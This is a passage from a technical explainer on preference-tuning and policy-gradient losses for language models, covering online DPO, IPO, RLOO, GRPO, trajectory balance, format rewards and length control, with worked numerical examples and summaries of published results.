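Online DPO pairs the best response with the worst, here A with D, and applies the ordinary DPO loss. Both implicit rewards are zero at the first update, so the σ factor is 0.5 and the coefficients are +0.05 for A and −0.05 for D. B and C do not affect the update. Scores of 0.61 for A and 0.49 for D would give the same update, because the loss depends only on the order of the scores.

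Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the same kind of pair with a squared loss. Let h be the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities:

h = log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

IPO loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

The IPO loss is lowest when h equals 1/(2β), which is 5 for β = 0.1. The chosen response has the coefficient 1/β − 2h and the rejected one its negative, so at the first update A gets +10 and D gets −10. The coefficients shrink to zero as h approaches 5 and change sign beyond it. In the pair worked through earlier, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, h is exactly 5, so IPO would leave the pair alone, while DPO, which has no such stopping point, would go on widening the gap. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues,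 2024) introduced the online version of IPO and describes the stopping point as a safeguard against drifting too far from the reference model. In practice, β also means something different for each loss. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.1 for DPO and 1.0 for IPO, which gives IPO a target gap of only 0.5.

Sampling from the current policy adds a complication that fixed data does not have. The parameters now affect the average loss in two ways, because they determine the loss on each pair and also which pairs turn up. The full derivative therefore has two parts:

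gradient of the average loss = average of [ gradient of the loss on the pair ] + average of [ loss on the pair × gradient of the log-probability of sampling that pair ]

Online DPO and online IPO compute only the part of the gradient that comes from the loss on the pair. The program samples two responses, obtains a label, and then treats the pair as fixed data. Guo and colleagues describe this as placing a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant, on both the sampling and the judging. The omitted part would do little good because it would lower the probability of pairs with a high loss. The policy could then reduce its loss by writing pairs that are easy to order, whether or not the answers were better.

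### Policy gradients with a group baseline

The older approach differentiates the sampling itself. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all possible responses, and only π depends on the parameters. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

gradient of expected reward = average, over responses sampled from π, of r(y) × gradient of log π(y)

This estimator is called REINFORCE and dates from 1992. Unmodified, it would give A, B, C and D the coefficients 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and so push up the probabilities of all four, including the bad one. With only four samples the update is mostly noise, but over very many samples it shifts probability from worse responses to better ones, because probabilities must add up to 1.

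Without a baseline, gradient estimates vary so much that learning is often slow and unstable. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, some typical reward for the prompt, from each response's reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being scored. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a one-line proof: the average gradient of log π is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1.

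With several samples per prompt, the other samples can supply the baseline. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied this idea to language models under the name REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). It first subtracts the penalty for leaving the reference model from each reward, and then compares each result with the average of the others:

R(y) = r(y) − β · log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ]

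coefficient of response i = R(y_i) − average of R over the other K − 1 responses

At the first update the penalty is zero, so R is the reward. A's reward is 0.9 and the other three responses average 0.433, so A's coefficient is +0.467. The coefficients for B, C and D are +0.067, −0.067 and −0.467.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the mean of the whole group, 0.55. The results, called advantages, are +0.35, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.35. Each is three quarters of the RLOO value, and in general the ratio is (K − 1)/K. As long as K stays the same, a slightly higher learning rate compensates for the difference.

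The original GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, 0.25, which gives 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. This division changes the training because it removes the spread of the rewards from the update. Four responses with scores of 0.59, 0.56, 0.55 and 0.52 would get the same four values, although their scores differ only a tenth as much and the reward model may not reliably distinguish them. With a verifier, the division favours prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. It raises the value for a single correct response out of eight from 0.875 to 2.65, but the value for each correct response in an evenly split group only from 0.5 to 1. Lanchantin and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

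Both methods are simpler than PPO, which trains an additional network to predict the reward from a partial response. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that language models don't need this network. The judge scores only finished responses, so the whole response can be treated as a single action. A pretrained model also concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, which keeps the noise in the gradient manageable. In their experiments on summaries and dialogue with Llama and Pythia models, a plain policy gradient had win rates 3.2 to 20.3 points higher than PPO's, and RLOO beat both PPO and DPO.

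### How the pairwise losses relate to the policy gradient

With K = 2, RLOO and online DPO both push up on the better response and down on the worse by an equal amount, but they weight pairs differently. RLOO weights each pair by the difference in rewards, so A against D counts seven times as much as B against C. Online DPO gives both pairs the same weight at the start, and later reduces the weight of pairs the policy has learned to order. Online DPO therefore does not follow the gradient of expected reward, and as Lanchantin and colleagues point out, no theorem establishes how much a given fall in the DPO loss will raise the reward.

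The two approaches become more similar when a verifier gives the scores and DPO uses every pairing of a correct with an incorrect response. Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean-centred advantages are +0.75 for each correct response and −0.25 for each incorrect one, a ratio of 3 to 1. Each correct response appears in six pairs and each incorrect one in two, so at the first update the averaged DPO loss weights them in the same ratio. The approaches then differ only in how much weight they give each prompt relative to the others. This may partly explain why Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial difference in reward when they added the GRPO loss to this version of DPO.

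Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO's average update follows a policy gradient. The quantity it increases is the policy's chance of beating another copy of itself, minus a KL penalty. The cross terms between the two responses vanish for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not bias a policy gradient. Each IPO update uses the gradients of both responses, which can make it less noisy than an update that uses only one.

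For online DPO they prove a weaker result, that the ideal policy of the KL-penalised objective is a stationary point, where the average update is zero, if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. This requires the labels to be random in the right proportions. If A has a reward of 0.9 and D has 0.2, D must win about a third of their comparisons. A program that always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen never picks D, so widening the policy's gap between A and D always lowers the loss.

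### The trajectory-balance loss

Trajectory balance starts from the formula for the ideal policy, π_opt = π_ref · e^(r/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and moving everything to one side gives an equation that the ideal policy satisfies for every response:

log Z + log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − r(y)/β = 0

The loss is the square of the left-hand side. Malkin, Jain and colleagues introduced it in *Trajectory balance* (2022) for generative flow networks, models that build objects such as molecules step by step. Z is still a sum over every possible text, so language-model versions commonly estimate it from the group:

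log Z_est = average over the group of [ r(y)/β − log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

In the example, the log-ratios are zero and r/β is 9, 6, 5 and 2, so log Z_est is 5.5 and the left-hand sides are −3.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +3.5. The gradient of a squared term is twice the term times the term's own gradient, and training steps in the opposite direction, so the coefficients are +7, +1, −1 and −7. These are the mean-centred advantages multiplied by 2/β, or 20. The estimate of Z also depends on the policy, but this doesn't change the gradient because the four left-hand sides sum to zero.

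| Method | A (0.9) | B (0.6) | C (0.5) | D (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | +0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Online IPO | +10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Mean-centred advantages | +0.35 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | +1.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| RLOO | +0.467 | +0.067 | −0.067 | −0.467 |
| Trajectory balance | +7 | +1 | −1 | −7 |

The coefficients are those of the first update, before any averaging over the group. Adam, the usual optimiser, reduces the effect of their overall scale by dividing each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A small constant in the divisor, epsilon, limits this rescaling. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO runs often diverged suddenly and that a larger epsilon made this less common. They suspect that when epsilon is very small, Adam turns near-zero gradients, which are mostly noise, into full-size steps.

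The match with the policy gradient continues after the first update. Substituting the estimate of Z into the loss shows that each coefficient is always 2/β times the mean-centred R, the penalised reward that RLOO uses. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, derive the general result that, on fresh samples, the average gradient of the squared loss is the gradient of the KL divergence from the ideal policy. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) covers the version with a learned Z, where β · log Z is the baseline.

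Trajectory balance is useful when a program reuses stored samples. If the program stores response A with its coefficient of +0.35, it raises A's probability again every time it reuses A. Trajectory balance instead stores the reward and recomputes the log-ratio under the current policy at each use, so the updates shrink as the policy approaches the target. For A and D, the target is a gap of (0.9 − 0.2)/β = 7 between their log-ratios, which makes A about 1,100 times as likely relative to D as it was under the reference model. For B and C, the target gap is only 1. IPO aims for a gap of 5 for any consistently labelled pair, whatever the rewards.

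The ideal policy makes every squared term zero, so it minimises the loss whichever model generated the samples. Fawkes and Hartford state that this guarantee requires a sampler that could produce every response the ideal policy could. The guarantee applies to the average over unlimited samples, but a finite store omits most responses.

Fawkes and Hartford identify a variant of this loss in the reports on Kimi K1.5 and K2, large models from the Chinese company Moonshot. The variant uses the sampling model as the reference and the group's mean reward in place of the estimate of Z. This saves a pass through the model and is exact as long as the policy has not changed since sampling. They also show that replacing the square with other convex functions gives the gradients of other divergences on fresh samples. Some of these divergences spread probability over more of the good responses, and language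 models trained with them kept their outputs more varied.

### Freezing or refreshing the reference model

Replacing the reference model after each round loosens the penalty, and the formula for the ideal policy shows by how much. If each round reached its ideal, it would multiply the previous round's probabilities by e^(r/β). After n rounds the total factor would be e^(nr/β), the same as training once against the frozen starting model with β/n in place of β. In the earlier toy case, where the better of two responses starts at a probability of 0.2 and β is 1, three rounds raise that probability to 0.40, then 0.65, then 0.83. Whether the looser penalty helps or harms the model depends on whether the rewards are sound.

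Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two ways of updating the reference model while training on fixed preference data. A hard update copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps. A soft update blends the policy's parameters into the reference model's with weight α at every step. With DPO on a summarisation task and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, updating the reference raised the win rate by 8.4 points over keeping it frozen. On a smaller Pythia model, α values around 0.5 to 0.6 and a τ of 512 worked well.

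Their explanation is that the loss flattens out as the margin of a pair grows, because the σ factor approaches zero. If the probabilities of both responses have been falling until then, the loss does little to reverse the fall. Refreshing resets the margin to zero and the σ factor to 0.5. The policies trained with refreshing also scored higher for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness at an equal KL distance from the starting model, so the gain does not come only from moving further from it.

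The evidence is more mixed for fresh samples. In the maths experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO with a frozen reference was more likely to collapse to very short responses, with lower reward on validation problems. On chat prompts, they kept the reference frozen and still got good results.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, propose that the reference should always be the model that wrote the current samples. The penalty then keeps the policy close to its sampler, which also limits how stale the samples can become. They trained Gemma-2B with the same total number of preference labels under each scheme and measured how often its summaries beat human-written ones. The fine-tuned model won 38.8% of comparisons, offline DPO 72.0%, online DPO with a frozen reference 77.2%, and their method 89.5%. Collecting labels in two phases instead of one raised offline DPO's win rate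 from 72.0% to 80.2%. Frequent refreshes made training unstable, so they trained five sets of small add-on weights (LoRA adapters) and merged them, and did the same for the baselines.

One weakness of this comparison is that the same DeBERTa-based reward model both labelled the training pairs and judged the final win rates. Results from Oh and colleagues showed that high win rates under such a judge can accompany lower benchmark accuracy. Refreshing the reference lets the policy move further towards whatever the judge scores highly, so some of the 12-point advantage over ordinary online DPO may not reflect better responses. A higher-quality frozen reference did not close the gap, which suggests that keeping the reference close to the sampler has some benefit regardless of the reference's quality.

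### Summing or averaging over tokens

Some methods, including the original GRPO, divide a response's log-probability by its number of tokens. If D, with its advantage of −0.35, is 100 tokens long, each token gets a coefficient of −0.0035. At 1,000 tokens, each would get −0.00035. Greater length therefore weakens both the per-token correction of bad answers and the per-token reinforcement of good ones. Summing the token log-probabilities without dividing gives every token the full −0.35 whatever the length, and long responses contribute more to the total update.

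Lanchantin and colleagues dropped the division by response length from GRPO because earlier work had shown that it can bias training and their own runs were less stable with it. DPO sums token log-probabilities without dividing by length, but they saw a similar trend when they added a length-averaged imitation term to it. That term can raise the probability of short responses more than that of long ones.

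### Correcting for stale samples

A policy gradient is correct only for samples from the current policy. If the samples came from an older copy, π_old, multiplying each sample's term by the importance weight π(y)/π_old(y) restores the correct average. Responses that have since become more likely then count for more. But the weight of a whole response is a product over its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become just 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, and that one response dominates the batch's gradient.

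PPO and GRPO therefore use a separate ratio for each token, and they clip it. With ρ for the ratio π(token)/π_old(token), A for the advantage and ε for the clipping limit, each token contributes

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

to the quantity that training maximises. Take ε = 0.2 and a token in response A whose ratio has risen to 1.3. The minimum is 1.2 × 0.35, a constant, so the token has no gradient and its probability gets no further push. A token in D stops in the same way once its ratio falls below 0.8. If a token has moved the wrong way, for instance a token in D with a ratio of 1.3, the minimum is the unclipped term and the correction goes through in full.

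Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average in preference training, and that removing it made no meaningful difference because their policies changed slowly between batches. Lanchantin and colleagues question using GRPO on old samples because the proof that per-token ratios give the right gradient relies on a separate advantage for each step, whereas GRPO has one advantage for the whole response. They therefore ran GRPO only on fresh samples, without importance weights.

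DPO has no formula of this kind to apply, because the loss is valid for any pair. One can still give more weight to the pairs that the policy might have written itself. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, multiply the DPO loss of each pair by w(chosen) · w(rejected), where

w(y) = exp( average over tokens of log[ π(token) / Σ π(v)² ] )

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. It equals the average probability of a token drawn from the policy at that position, so typical text from the policy gets a weight near 1. If the policy gives a response's tokens a probability of 0.2 where tokens drawn from the policy would average 0.6, the response gets a weight of one third, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of one ninth. The program treats the weights as constants and does no sampling.

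On the UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses other models wrote, the weighting raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over five runs. Without the correction for the policy's own typical probabilities, the Mistral result was 22.0%. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as weighting by both, while weighting by the chosen response alone was mostly worse than plain DPO. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that a small share of rejected responses from the policy itself helps.

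Changing the data raised the score far more than changing the weights did. When Zhou and colleagues built new pairs from five of the model's own samples and one GPT-4-turbo response per prompt, plain DPO's score rose from 20.6% to 37.9% on the Mistral model. Some of that gain probably comes from the GPT-4-turbo responses, since the benchmark compares models with GPT-4-turbo. The weighting also reduced maths performance in one setting. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 75.1% of the school maths problems in GSM8K after DPO on the mixed data, but only 66.7% after the weighted version.

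### Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony

In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) built a training system that uses trajectory balance because it can reuse old samples. Generating a response takes one pass through the model per token, while computing the log-probability of a finished response takes a single pass. Their system separates generation from training so that the trainer doesn't have to wait for new responses. Several searchers, each with a slightly outdated copy of the policy, continuously generate and score responses. One trainer updates the policy from a replay buffer, which stores prompts, responses and rewards.

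Every k updates, the searchers send their new samples to the buffer and receive the latest weights. For each prompt in a batch, the trainer draws recent samples with probability m. Otherwise it draws from the whole buffer, choosing by reward in the summarisation runs. Recent samples are at most 2k − 1 updates old, and the others can be almost as old as the run. The loss is the trajectory-balance loss, with Z estimated from each prompt's group of responses, and is implemented by modifying an existing RLOO trainer. Because the gradient is noisy, each group has 20 responses, compared with about 4 in comparable methods.

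The preference-tuning experiment trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using reward models trained on human preferences. The standard run had 256 updates, each on 8 prompts, with k = 10, m = 0.5 and 10,000 responses in the buffer at the start. β fell from 1 to 0.05 early in the run. The system ran on four A100 graphics processors, three for searching and one for training, and was about 5 times as fast as an asynchronous form of online DPO that Noukhovitch and colleagues had already optimised for speed. With the largest model, which has 2.8 billion parameters, it was 3.8 times as fast, partly because a memory-saving technique slowed training.

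A larger reward model judged the summaries. For the 410-million-parameter model, the win rate was 86%, against 85% for online DPO, 86% for PPO and 82% for RLOO, and all four stayed about equally close to the reference model. The summaries were about as good as those from the best baselines, and the main gain was speed. However, the 86% came from a longer run of 625 updates with two searchers, and the fivefold speed-up came from a different run. Bartoldson and colleagues took the baseline results from earlier work, and their system changes the loss, the group size and the hardware arrangement together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

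Even with this loss, the age of the samples mattered. The 410-million-parameter model won 80% of comparisons with m = 0.6 and 82% with m = 0.5, but only 67% with m = 0.4. School maths was even more sensitive to this, so Bartoldson and colleagues used m = 0.95 and refreshed the searchers every 2 updates, which kept nearly all the training data recent. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40.3% to 54.6%, averaged over three 82-minute runs. That was 1.8 points higher than with asynchronous DPO, and training was 1.5 times as fast.

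## Requiring a template or a length

The training methods described so far accept sampled responses in any form and leave a judge to decide how good each one is. In practice, developers also require the output to have a certain form so that a verifier can find and check the answer, software can separate the model's reasoning from the reply that the user sees, and another program can parse any tool calls.

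In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on logic puzzles in which a formula links several true-or-false variables. The model must give its answer as a string of zeros and ones, for instance one digit per variable. A search pattern extracts the string and a solver checks it against the formula, so the verifier can accept any valid solution, not only a stored one. But small models may make slips when writing long strings, and these then count as mistakes in logic.

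A requirement on form can act at several points in training:

- **The prompt.** The developer describes the form and hopes that the model complies.
- **A filter before pairing.** A program drops responses or pairs that break the rule.
- **The reward.** Responses in the right form earn extra, or responses in the wrong form earn less.
- **The loss.** The program gives certain tokens or whole responses less weight in the update, or none.

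A program can also block tokens that would break the form while the model is writing, which is the subject of the next section.

Zhao and colleagues cut responses off at 8,192 tokens and excluded the unfinished ones from the loss. Unfinished responses would otherwise earn nothing for correctness and tend to lose probability, which would penalize sound arguments that exceeded the limit and push the model towards shorter responses.

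The best prompt depends on the text the model was pretrained on. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, describes reinforcement learning that starts from a base model, one with no fine-tuning on example answers. Simple prompts did far better than the usual template with thinking tags, because the pretraining text contained little special formatting. The team wrote a separate prompt for each domain and chose it by how often at least one of several samples was correct. Starting with a template that doesn't suit the model can make later training look more effective than it is, because some of the measured gain comes only from the model adapting to the template.

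The same team put all its fine-tuning examples for tool use into one format, with calls written as Python code between fixed tags, and found this uniformity crucial for stable behaviour. In early tests, tags with their own tokens in the vocabulary worked better than tags spelled out as ordinary text.

### Judging the response, training the thought

When a template separates reasoning from the reply, the developer has to decide which part the judge should assess. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) introduced an early answer, Thought Preference Optimization. Most chat models then replied directly, and there were no reward models for assessing private thoughts. The method works in rounds:

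1. The prompt asks the model to write its thoughts first and its response after a fixed marker. A generic version leaves the content of the thoughts open, while a specific version asks for a draft and an evaluation of the draft.
2. The model writes eight outputs for each instruction, at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95.
3. A program splits each output at the marker and passes only the response to the judge.
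4. After a correction for length, the program takes the outputs with the best and the worst response as the preference pair. Both sides of the pair include the thought.
5. DPO on these pairs produces the model for the next round, which uses 5,000 new instructions. The program discards the old pairs.

DPO acts on the whole output, so a thought becomes more probable if a good response followed it. The developer doesn't need a judge for thoughts, and the model can write rough drafts and make mistakes in its thoughts that a reader would dislike. However, the signal is noisy because a good response can follow a useless thought, and DPO then reinforces both.

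The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the method with a direct baseline trained the same way but without thoughts. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was the better of two judges.

| Round | Direct baseline | Generic thoughts | Specific thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 17.3% | 16.4% |
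| 1 | 37.6% | 32.8% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 41.1% | 43.0% | 44.9% |
| 3 | 45.2% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 48.4% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

Asking the untrained model for thoughts made it worse, and the method needed two rounds of training to overtake the baseline. The published advantage of 4.1 points compares the best round of each. After four rounds of both, the advantage was 2.4 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult requests, the best results were 37.3% for the method and 33.0% for the baseline.

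The method did not help with maths. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the starting model scored 69.7% when the prompt asked for only the number. Direct training lowered this to 51.3%, and models trained with thoughts scored lower still. Only 2.2% of the training instructions were about maths, and the judge could not check answers.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 showed that rewarding correct final answers could produce long and effective reasoning, and most later work on reasoning uses verifiers. Two features of the older method are still common. A template separates the reasoning from the answer, and the whole output is trained on a judgment of the answer. The LLM-jp-4 recipe, for example, has both features.

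Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Then Action*, reduce the noise in the reward signal for thoughts. Their model writes a short plan before its reasoning. They sample several plans per problem, continue each one several times, and reward each plan by the share of its continuations that reach the correct answer. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy on four maths benchmarks was 52.7% with one continuation per plan and 58.5% with three. Some of that gain may come from having more samples.

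### Format rewards

A format reward adds a small amount to the score of a response that follows the template. Designs differ in how they treat a response that follows only part of the template or gives the right answer in the wrong form.

Zhao and colleagues give partial credit for following a template of four tags, which open and close the reasoning and the answer. Each tag that appears exactly once earns a quarter of the first format reward. The second equals the share of the text that lies within a correctly ordered template. Each format reward has a weight of 0.05, compared with 1.0 for a correct answer.

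Dou and colleagues add 0.2 if the response follows their template exactly and nothing otherwise, whether or not the answer is correct. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about what characters in stories believe. A response in the right form gets 0.1, and a correct answer gets a further 1 only if the form is right.

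The table applies each rule to a response that lacks the closing answer tag, assuming the verifier can still find the answer. It leaves out the terms Dou and colleagues add for plan quality and length.

| Response | Partial credit | Additive bonus | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, full template | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Correct, one tag missing | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wrong, full template | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
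| Wrong, one tag missing | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit helps when the model has not yet produced a complete template, because a response with three tags still scores higher than one with two. The gate suits applications in which software cannot use a malformed answer. However, it ranks a wrong answer in the right form above a correct one with a missing tag, and it makes full rewards rarer. If a model solves a problem half the time but follows the template only a fifth of the time, and the two are independent, 10% of its responses earn the full reward. In a group of eight responses, the chance that at least one earns it is 57%, compared with more than 99% if correctness alone were enough.

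The size of the bonus can be misleading. Suppose all eight responses to a hard prompt are wrong, five follow the template, and the bonus is 0.1. The rewards are then 0.1 five times and 0 three times, with a mean of 0.0625 and a standard deviation of about 0.0484. GRPO with division by the standard deviation gives these advantages:

well formatted: (0.1 − 0.0625) / 0.0484 ≈ +0.77

badly formatted: (0 − 0.0625) / 0.0484 ≈ −1.29

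A group with five correct and three wrong answers would have the same advantages. The eight wrong answers would produce no update without the bonus, so the whole update comes from the bonus and makes the five well-formatted ones more probable. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages, apart from the effect of the small constant that some programs add to the divisor. If the program subtracts the mean but doesn't divide, the advantages are +0.0375 and −0.0625, a tenth of those for five correct answers out of eight.

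Such groups are common when a weak model is trained on hard problems. Zhao and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that could barely solve their puzzles, and they divided by the standard deviation. Sarangi and Salam normalise rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group, so correct answers to other prompts keep the bonus small by comparison.

Learning the template first does little harm, and the effect disappears once all eight responses comply, because a bonus that every response receives cancels out. The effect returns when one response doesn't follow the template. That response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, whether the answers are all correct or all wrong. A developer can prevent this by leaving out groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, by not dividing by the group's standard deviation, or by dropping the bonus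 once compliance is high.

The same thing can happen with much larger rewards for correctness. Before its DPO stage, *Q-Reflector* used GRPO with rewards of +2 or +2.5 for a correct verdict, −2 or −2.5 for a wrong one, and 0.1 for the right format. It drew four samples per input. If a model is right 80% of the time, its four verdicts on an input are all right or all wrong in about 41% of cases. Any update from those groups comes from the format reward alone, which is given when the required fields are present and in order, whether or not their content makes sense.

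A required form can also limit where a learned skill applies. Sarangi and Salam trained models on a version of FANToM, a set of questions about conversations, with only two possible answers. Accuracy rose from 27% to about 92%. On another version, which asks for a list of the characters who know a fact, the untrained model scored 43% and none of the trained models scored above 45.9%.

### Keeping format out of the pairs

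DPO has no reward term that could include a bonus, but it can learn format from the preference pairs. *Q-Reflector* prevents this by keeping only pairs in which both responses satisfy the output format and neither is truncated, so the two responses differ in whether their verdicts are correct.

Without the filter, the rejected response might lack a field, and the model could widen the margin just by learning to include it. Suppose this alone opens a gap of 20 between the two log-ratios. With β = 0.1, the margin between the implicit rewards is 2, and the σ factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.12. Anything else the model could learn from the pair, such as which verdict was right, then gets about a quarter of its original weight. A truncated rejected response has a similar effect, because the model can widen the margin by learning to finish sooner.

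Thought Preference Optimization adds outputs that a program cannot split into a thought and a response to the training data as rejected examples. Without these examples, the share of such errors fluctuated during training and was sometimes hard to control. They usually made up no more than 10% of the rejected responses in a round, though the specific thought prompt produced more of these errors.

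The two choices fit different starting points. *Q-Reflector* had already learned its format through supervised fine-tuning, distillation from a larger model and a format reward, so it had little left to learn from malformed examples. *Thinking LLMs* had introduced the format only through a prompt. A developer whose model makes many format errors can use the malformed outputs as rejected examples for a few rounds and then filter them out, as long as they measure format compliance and answer quality separately to see which has improved.

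Sometimes the form is exactly what a developer wants the pairs to teach. Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*, train a model that turns questions into database queries. Simple questions need no reasoning, and reasoning about them wastes tokens. For each question, they sample 16 outputs with a prompt that requires reasoning and 16 with a prompt that forbids it, and count the correct ones:

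- If every direct output is correct, a direct output is chosen over one with reasoning, even if that one is also correct.
- If reasoning succeeds more often, a correct output with reasoning is chosen over an incorrect direct one.
- If direct output succeeds more often but not always, a correct direct output is chosen over an incorrect one with reasoning.
- If both succeed equally often but not always, both responses have the same randomly selected form.

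Training then uses a third prompt, which lets the model choose the form. The model wrote the responses itself, but for different prompts from the one used in training.

On the Spider benchmark, the resulting model answered 86.2% of questions correctly when it always picked the most probable token, using 25% fewer tokens than a model trained to reason every time. DPO on pairs in which both responses contained reasoning lowered accuracy from 84.6% after fine-tuning to 69.1%, although the same model reached 83.3% with a majority vote over eight sampled answers. On BIRD, a harder benchmark, accuracy without voting fell from 56.9% to 54.0%. Matching the form of both responses keeps format out of the comparison, but training can still lower accuracy.

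### Why responses grow longer

Preference training often changes the length of a model's outputs even when nobody asks for it, and one cause is the judge that labels the pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a study of training on pairs from weak models, compared labels from GPT-4o with a simple rule that prefers the larger model's response. Training on the GPT-4o labels gave outputs about 200 characters longer.

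The rule also has a length bias, because larger models write more. In *Olmo 3*, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs made with the rule, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs labelled by a GPT model.

The DPO loss can amplify a difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses because it sums over tokens. Suppose training makes every token in both responses 1% more probable than under the reference model. A chosen response of 600 tokens then has a log-ratio of about 6, and a rejected response of 300 tokens has a log-ratio of about 3. The margin between them has grown by about 3, even though every token's probability rose by the same proportion.

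Repeated rounds make responses longer still, because the model that generates the next set of pairs has already learned to write longer responses. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes this loop for a model that labels its own responses with its implicit reward. In *Thinking LLMs*, the direct baseline's responses grew by about 15% in a single round without length control.

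### Controlling length

The loss itself can control for length. SimPO, proposed by Meng and colleagues in 2024, averages the log-probability over tokens instead of summing it. In the example above, both responses would then have gained 0.01 per token, and the margin would not have moved. As with GRPO, the weakness is that each token of a long bad answer gets a weaker correction. SamPO, covered in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), keeps the sum but downsamples the token terms so that the longer response does not dominate.

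Some filters remove preference pairs whose responses differ too much in length. LLM-jp-4 allowed the longer response at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter, while *Olmo 3* limited the difference to 100 tokens in its chat data. The fixed limit is loose for short answers, where it accepts 20 tokens against 120, and strict for long ones, where it rejects 2,000 against 2,150. The ratio limit would reject the first pair and accept the second. Neither filter ensures that chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, because the chosen response could still be slightly longer in every pair.

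A penalty changes which responses make up the pair. Thought Preference Optimization rescales the scores and the lengths of a prompt's responses to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then computes

adjusted score = rescaled score − ρ · rescaled length

For example, four responses might have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and lengths of 900, 400, 300 and 400 tokens. Without a penalty, the first is the chosen response. With ρ = 0.3, the first response's adjusted score is 0.58 and the second's is 0.86, so the second is chosen instead. The rejected response is the fourth, which is also 400 tokens long. The developers set ρ to the smallest value at which the chosen responses were no longer than the rejected ones on average, and response length then grew little over the rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* uses a similar penalty. Chosen responses were on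 average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones without it and 21 characters shorter with it.

In reinforcement learning, the length penalty can be part of the reward. Dou and colleagues use the length of the shortest correct response to a problem as the target, and give a bonus that shrinks as a response's length moves away from it. Hard problems therefore get longer targets. But wrong responses also earn the bonus if they have the right length, and a short response that is correct by luck can set the target too low.

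All of these methods push length in one direction for every prompt. Length-instruction fine-tuning, also in the survey, instead adds a length limit to some training prompts and uses DPO to train the model to obey it. This suits products whose users sometimes want a sentence and sometimes a page.

### Length control before reinforcement learning

Shorter responses can reduce accuracy, at least at first. When the *Olmo 3* team applied its 100-token limit to the DPO data for its Instruct models, which answer without a long reasoning phase, scores fell on maths benchmarks such as MATH and AIME. Accuracy on these benchmarks tends to rise with response length. The team accepted the lower scores because its testers nearly always preferred the model that gave shorter responses.

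After reinforcement learning, the model that had gone through length control outperformed the one that had started with higher scores. It also improved more steadily on most benchmarks, while runs from the uncontrolled model showed earlier signs of instability or decline. The team suggests that the token limit explains this. At the 7-billion-parameter size, responses in reinforcement learning were limited to about 8,000 tokens, and a model that needs fewer tokens per step can fit more useful work within that limit.

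This explanation is plausible, but the team presents it as a conjecture and does not isolate the token limit as the cause. The pairs also came from other models, so the result is about offline DPO as preparation for training on the model's own samples. The result gives developers a reason not to choose the starting point for reinforcement learning by benchmark score alone. The team did not apply the limit to its Think models, which are meant to reason at length, because longer responses help on reasoning tasks.

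### Drift towards the thinking mode

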